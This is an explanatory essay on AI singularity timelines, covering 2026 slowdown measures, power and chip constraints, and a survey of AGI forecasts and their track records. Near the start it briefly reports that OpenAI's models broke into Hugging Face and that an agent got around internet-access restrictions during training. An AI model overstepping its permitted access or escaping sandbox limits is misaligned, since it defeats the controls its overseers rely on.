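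In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. As Shivam explains, they asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can track. They did not ask governments to slow development yet, so the letter does not itself limit the pace. The preparation could still save time in an emergency, since officials would otherwise have to devise the methods while the technology was speeding up.

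The companies' own pauses affected development directly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause until it had additional safeguards. It still had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, but three of its unreleased models finished training between July and October.

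| Brake | What it slows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Use | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Development, slightly | From January 2027 |
| Texas pause on grid approvals for data centres | Both, by limiting computing power | Began in August 2026 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Neither | A request to governments |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Development | Ended in August |
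| OpenAI's September pause | Development, and use inside the company | Until OpenAI has further safeguards |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | Development | Lasted several weeks |

Most of these limits are short, narrow or not yet in force. The Texas pause is the only one in the table that restricts physical supply, and a long pause could slow both laboratories and their customers.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

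President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and just under half thought competing with China was highly important. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, so voters who want a slowdown have no obvious party to support. That may be why such a large majority has had so little effect on federal policy.

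Companies have a similar problem. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 89 to 130 days, a laboratory that stopped for six months while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of about 2.6 to 4. It might close some of that gap by copying its rivals, but its customers could leave in the meantime.

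An agreement to slow down together would remove this disadvantage if each side could verify that the others were complying. Public trust in the US and China, where many of the leading developers are, is also low. In Pew's international survey, a median of 37% trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the EU.

Rivalry between countries does less to speed up the adoption of AI than its development. A government that fears losing a race can finance laboratories and approve power stations, but it can't easily make a hospital trust a new diagnostic tool.

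### Electricity, chips and internet access

Even if the public welcomed AI, the available computing power would limit how much of it people could use. Suppose, using an invented figure, that an AI doing one person's job draws one kilowatt around the clock. A hundred million AI workers would then need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity that the US uses on average. Building that many power stations and the lines to connect them would take many years.

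Better software could reduce the need much sooner. If running these systems became three times as efficient every year, the same work would take only about 11 gigawatts two years later. However, developers have tended to use such gains for more capable models and longer tasks, so total demand can rise even as each task takes less electricity. Electricity therefore seriously limits how fast people can adopt any one generation of AI, but it is less certain to limit what AI can eventually do.

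Chips are harder to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A new chip factory takes years to build. When chips are scarce, laboratories have to choose between serving customers and doing research. Mass adoption could then slow AI progress for a time, although revenue from customers would help pay for more chips later.

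Poorer countries often lack the basic infrastructure for AI. The International Monetary Fund's 2026 paper on sub-Saharan Africa, summarised in Nairametrics' *IMF*, estimates that AI could raise the region's output by about 4% over ten years if governments improve electricity, internet access and digital skills. Without those reforms, the gain could be only 0.2%, which the lead author, Martin Schindler, called "a rounding error". Around half of the region's people lack reliable power. In 2024, only 38% of Africans used the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide.

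Africa also has only about 160 data centres, nearly half of them in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. A clinic in Malawi can use a model that runs in Europe, so having few local data centres is less of an obstacle, but the clinic still needs power and an internet connection. Co-author Andrew Tiffin thinks new data centres could give investors a reason to finance power supplies.

The larger of the two estimates amounts to less than half a percentage point of growth a year, which is far from explosive. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but only about 2% of its output, so world output could grow explosively while the region's economy barely changed.

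## Surveys and forecasts of when it might happen

People have predicted dates for machine superintelligence since the 1960s, and nearly all the well-known dates that have passed were too early. Current forecasts for very capable AI range from 2027 to about 2050. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things, and few are predicting a singularity itself.

### Dates that have passed and dates still to come

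Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, incorrectly predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the essay that introduced the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. He estimated that ten trillion calculations a second would match the human brain, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it several years early, but none could think like a person. If his estimate of the brain was right, computing power was not enough without the software to use it.

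In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the first prediction is hard to refute because a defender could argue that the means existed by then and nobody had yet worked out how to use them.

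| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec: supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | Hardware arrived early, human-level intelligence did not |
| Vinge: technical means for superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed on most readings |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
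| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's 2029 date is the easiest of the unresolved forecasts to check, because he has a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes as human in two-hour typed interviews with each judge. His 2045 date has no comparable test.

The table lists famous enthusiasts, but their colleagues were often more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents to a survey Donald Michie published in 1973 thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and so far they have not been wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dated predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to be exciting but too distant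 to be proved wrong soon.

These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to think human-level AI is still far away. Simon and Good had no machine that could do more than a few narrow tasks, so they had almost nothing to extrapolate from. Forecasters today can measure how fast AI is improving, though they still have to guess how much improvement human-level AI would require.

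### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, inviting people who have published at leading conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so the rounds are comparable.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions include the line "Think feasibility, not adoption." A separate question is about when machines could do every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

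| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, found that researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

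AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian summary, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and that about 10% of recipients answered. The result could be biased if people who think about AGI a lot were more willing to answer. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. The figure of 2042 is therefore best read as the view of published academics and industry researchers in late 2024.

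Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a similar date in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, from an older survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the answers gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050. Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that these groups expected it soonest.

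### A panel and a forecasting website

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026.

Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The forecast date is when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so it includes any time they need to be persuaded.

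The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, an even chance by 2050 under that condition is only a 40% chance overall. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians of many people's answers as one person's answers.

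A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert adopted the average expert's forecast, that forecast would still span a wide range of dates.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, gives earlier dates. In late July 2026, the median forecast for its "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, also found central estimates in the 2030s, both in prediction markets and in models based on computing power.

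To count in the Metaculus forecast, an AI system must answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. An AI that could do all of a laboratory's research but couldn't build the car would not count. Participants are volunteers, so they may be unusually interested in AI and expect it sooner than other people do. But they can respond to news within hours, while the newest AI Impacts answers took 21 months to appear.

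### The AI Futures Project

The earliest of the main forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group forecasts several milestones on the way to superintelligence. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather have an all-AI research staff than the best human researchers working without AI. An AI that could automate all white-collar work comes later.

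Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, base much of their forecast on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. On these estimates, the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

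The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value. If AI now made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030. With the original starting value but a doubling time of twelve months instead of five, it would move to late 2030. Much of the evidence for a short doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The forecasters allow for exaggeration and correctly point out that a constant bias would not create a trend, but the staff may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic.

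The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | The group's model gives May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Every author thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

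The rows cover different milestones, and in December 2025 the model's dates differed from Kokotajlo's own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that even in April 2025 the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. They set it in 2027 because Kokotajlo considered that the single most likely year. The dates for the December 2025 model come from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that this model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than its predecessor's, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected.

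The November change was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast and found that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had thought events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027.

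The group was right to respond to important new evidence. But METR's estimate had a wide range, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it, so a forecast that moves by three years mainly because of that estimate could easily move back. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR's report had ignored months of similar evidence from the companies.

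All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters adopted this condition explicitly in August because they thought it more useful to predict what was technically possible than to guess at government policy. Their dates are therefore earlier than they would be if the forecast allowed for deliberate slowdowns, especially after a year in which OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training.

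### How much definitions and wording explain

The four main current forecasts differ in whom they ask, what they count and what they assume.

| Source | What has to exist | Date with even odds | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes four tests, including building a model car | 2032 | None |
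| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A product that beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

Some of the spread is to be expected because the definitions differ. AI research is one occupation, so AI could take it over years before it could do everyone else's work. AI Impacts' definition includes physical tasks and the panel's does not, so the researchers should have given a later date than the panel, but theirs was eight years earlier. The panel's requirements for a commercial product and majority agreement might explain a few years of that gap, but the two groups probably also disagree about AI.

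Wording can matter as much as definitions. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but not every occupation until 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do every task in an occupation could do the whole job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers do not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the occupation question follows questions about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a priest or a judge may give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

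*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap differently, saying that the date for occupations also includes economic deployment. The gap would then be an estimate of the adoption lag. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the question as being about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which means that machines could do them, whether or not anyone uses the machines. The 56-year gap therefore mostly shows how much these answers depend on the question.

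Respondents may also pay little attention to exact definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" people can do. Leaving the hardest tasks out of the definition should bring the date forward, but the respondents' answer was 2060, nearly the same as in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022.

### How earlier forecasts fared

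Experts have recently tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests with clear scores. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, in which researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting and discussing major risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Three years later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

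One unlikely event proves little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But the forecasts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

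Forecasts about society have underestimated the pace of change less consistently. According to Portfolio, the panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. Bick and colleagues put the share at 6.3% in mid-2026, up 0.6 percentage points in roughly a year. It would have to rise by about 2.6 points a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030. The experts may therefore have underestimated what AI could do but overestimated how fast people would use it. However, the two estimates may count hours differently, and adoption could speed up.

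The AI Futures Project has a similar record. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project judged that its scenario had been accurate about coding in early 2026. Its biggest error was expecting the public to regard AI as a much more important issue by then. It had also expected China to bring its AI projects together under state direction, but saw no sign of this.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts were good too. In a 2021 essay about the years to 2026, he anticipated models that reason step by step and American limits on chip exports. This is a reason to take him seriously, but so many people forecast AI that some would have done well by luck. Predicting five years of AI development also doesn't show that he can predict an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent.

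### What forecasters expect after AGI

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about a version of Good's argument, in which the feedback from AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In the 2016 round, published in 2017, 12% thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17% thought it "likely", 21% chose "about even", and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

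Later rounds were slightly more favourable to the argument. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being right, and in 2023 a majority again gave it at least an even chance. Researchers came to expect capable AI almost twenty years sooner, but they did not become much more convinced that it would set off an explosion.

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines, but only 10% within two years. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2042, the date given by AI Impacts, a 30-year delay would put the acceleration in 2072.

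*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. The laboratory researchers see unreleased systems, but they also work among people who believe in those systems and often own shares in their company, so neither group is clearly more reliable.

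A newer poll shows how loosely people use the terms. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, and 26% said there was already AI that helps create better versions of itself with less and less human involvement. Yet 52% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points even if the sample was representative.

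Forecasts of economic growth are much more modest. The median in the survey by Tetlock and others, 2.5% a year, is less than a tenth of the usual threshold for explosive growth. But a median can stay low even when a forecaster sees a small chance of extreme growth. For example, a forecaster who assigns a 90% probability to 2.2% growth and a 10% probability to 15% growth has a median of 2.2% but an average of about 3.5%.

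A survey can avoid this problem by asking separately what would happen if AI advanced fast. METR (2025) tried such questions with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey about the social effects of faster AI research. The pilot had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, enough to test the questions but too few to show what economists or AI researchers in general believe.

The panel's survey comes closest to forecasting a singularity with a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge used for the singularity. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

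On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by then. Extreme views affect an average more than a median, but some of the panel apparently expect AI to transform society before it meets their definition of AGI.

### From an arrival date to a singularity

A predicted date for AGI is therefore not a predicted date for a singularity, because a singularity also requires progress to speed up. If a singularity has to change ordinary life, people must also adopt the technology.

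The next table adds an adoption lag to three of the dates above. The short lag is the nine years that the public web took to reach half of US adults, and the long one is the roughly 40 years that electricity took to supply half of US factory power. The resulting dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on AI speeding up progress once it arrives.

| Arrival of capable AI | Wide use after 9 years | Wide use after 40 years |
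|---|---|---|
| 2027 (AI Futures Project) | 2036 | 2067 |
| 2042 (AI Impacts) | 2051 | 2082 |
| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2059 | 2090 |

Changing the arrival date moves the result by up to 23 years, while changing the adoption lag moves it by 31, so on these figures uncertainty about adoption matters somewhat more. This depends on accepting electricity as the comparison for the long lag. If the long lag were instead the 25 years that personal computers took to reach half of US homes, changing the lag would move the result by only 16 years, and the arrival date would matter more.

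Estimates based on either lag could also be wrong. The nine-year lag measures only access, so 2036 is probably too early for a full economic transformation even if AI arrives in 2027. The later dates may be too late because they count adoption from AI's arrival, and people have been adopting AI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By 2042, firms might already have the software, rules and habits that a more capable system needs.

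The table would look very different if effects can begin inside a few laboratories. Research could then accelerate without waiting for wider adoption, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about when the AI will arrive. The remaining delay would be the time research AI takes to produce much broader abilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect that to be short, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Hospitals and accounting firms could still take decades to adopt it, so the first column of dates would apply to the laboratories and the other two to everyone else.

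For the two later forecasts, the effects could start before the date in the first column. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in law and accounting as well as in AI research. If AI took over AI research ten years before it met the rest of the definition, an acceleration could begin around 2040 even if the panel's 2050 forecast was correct.
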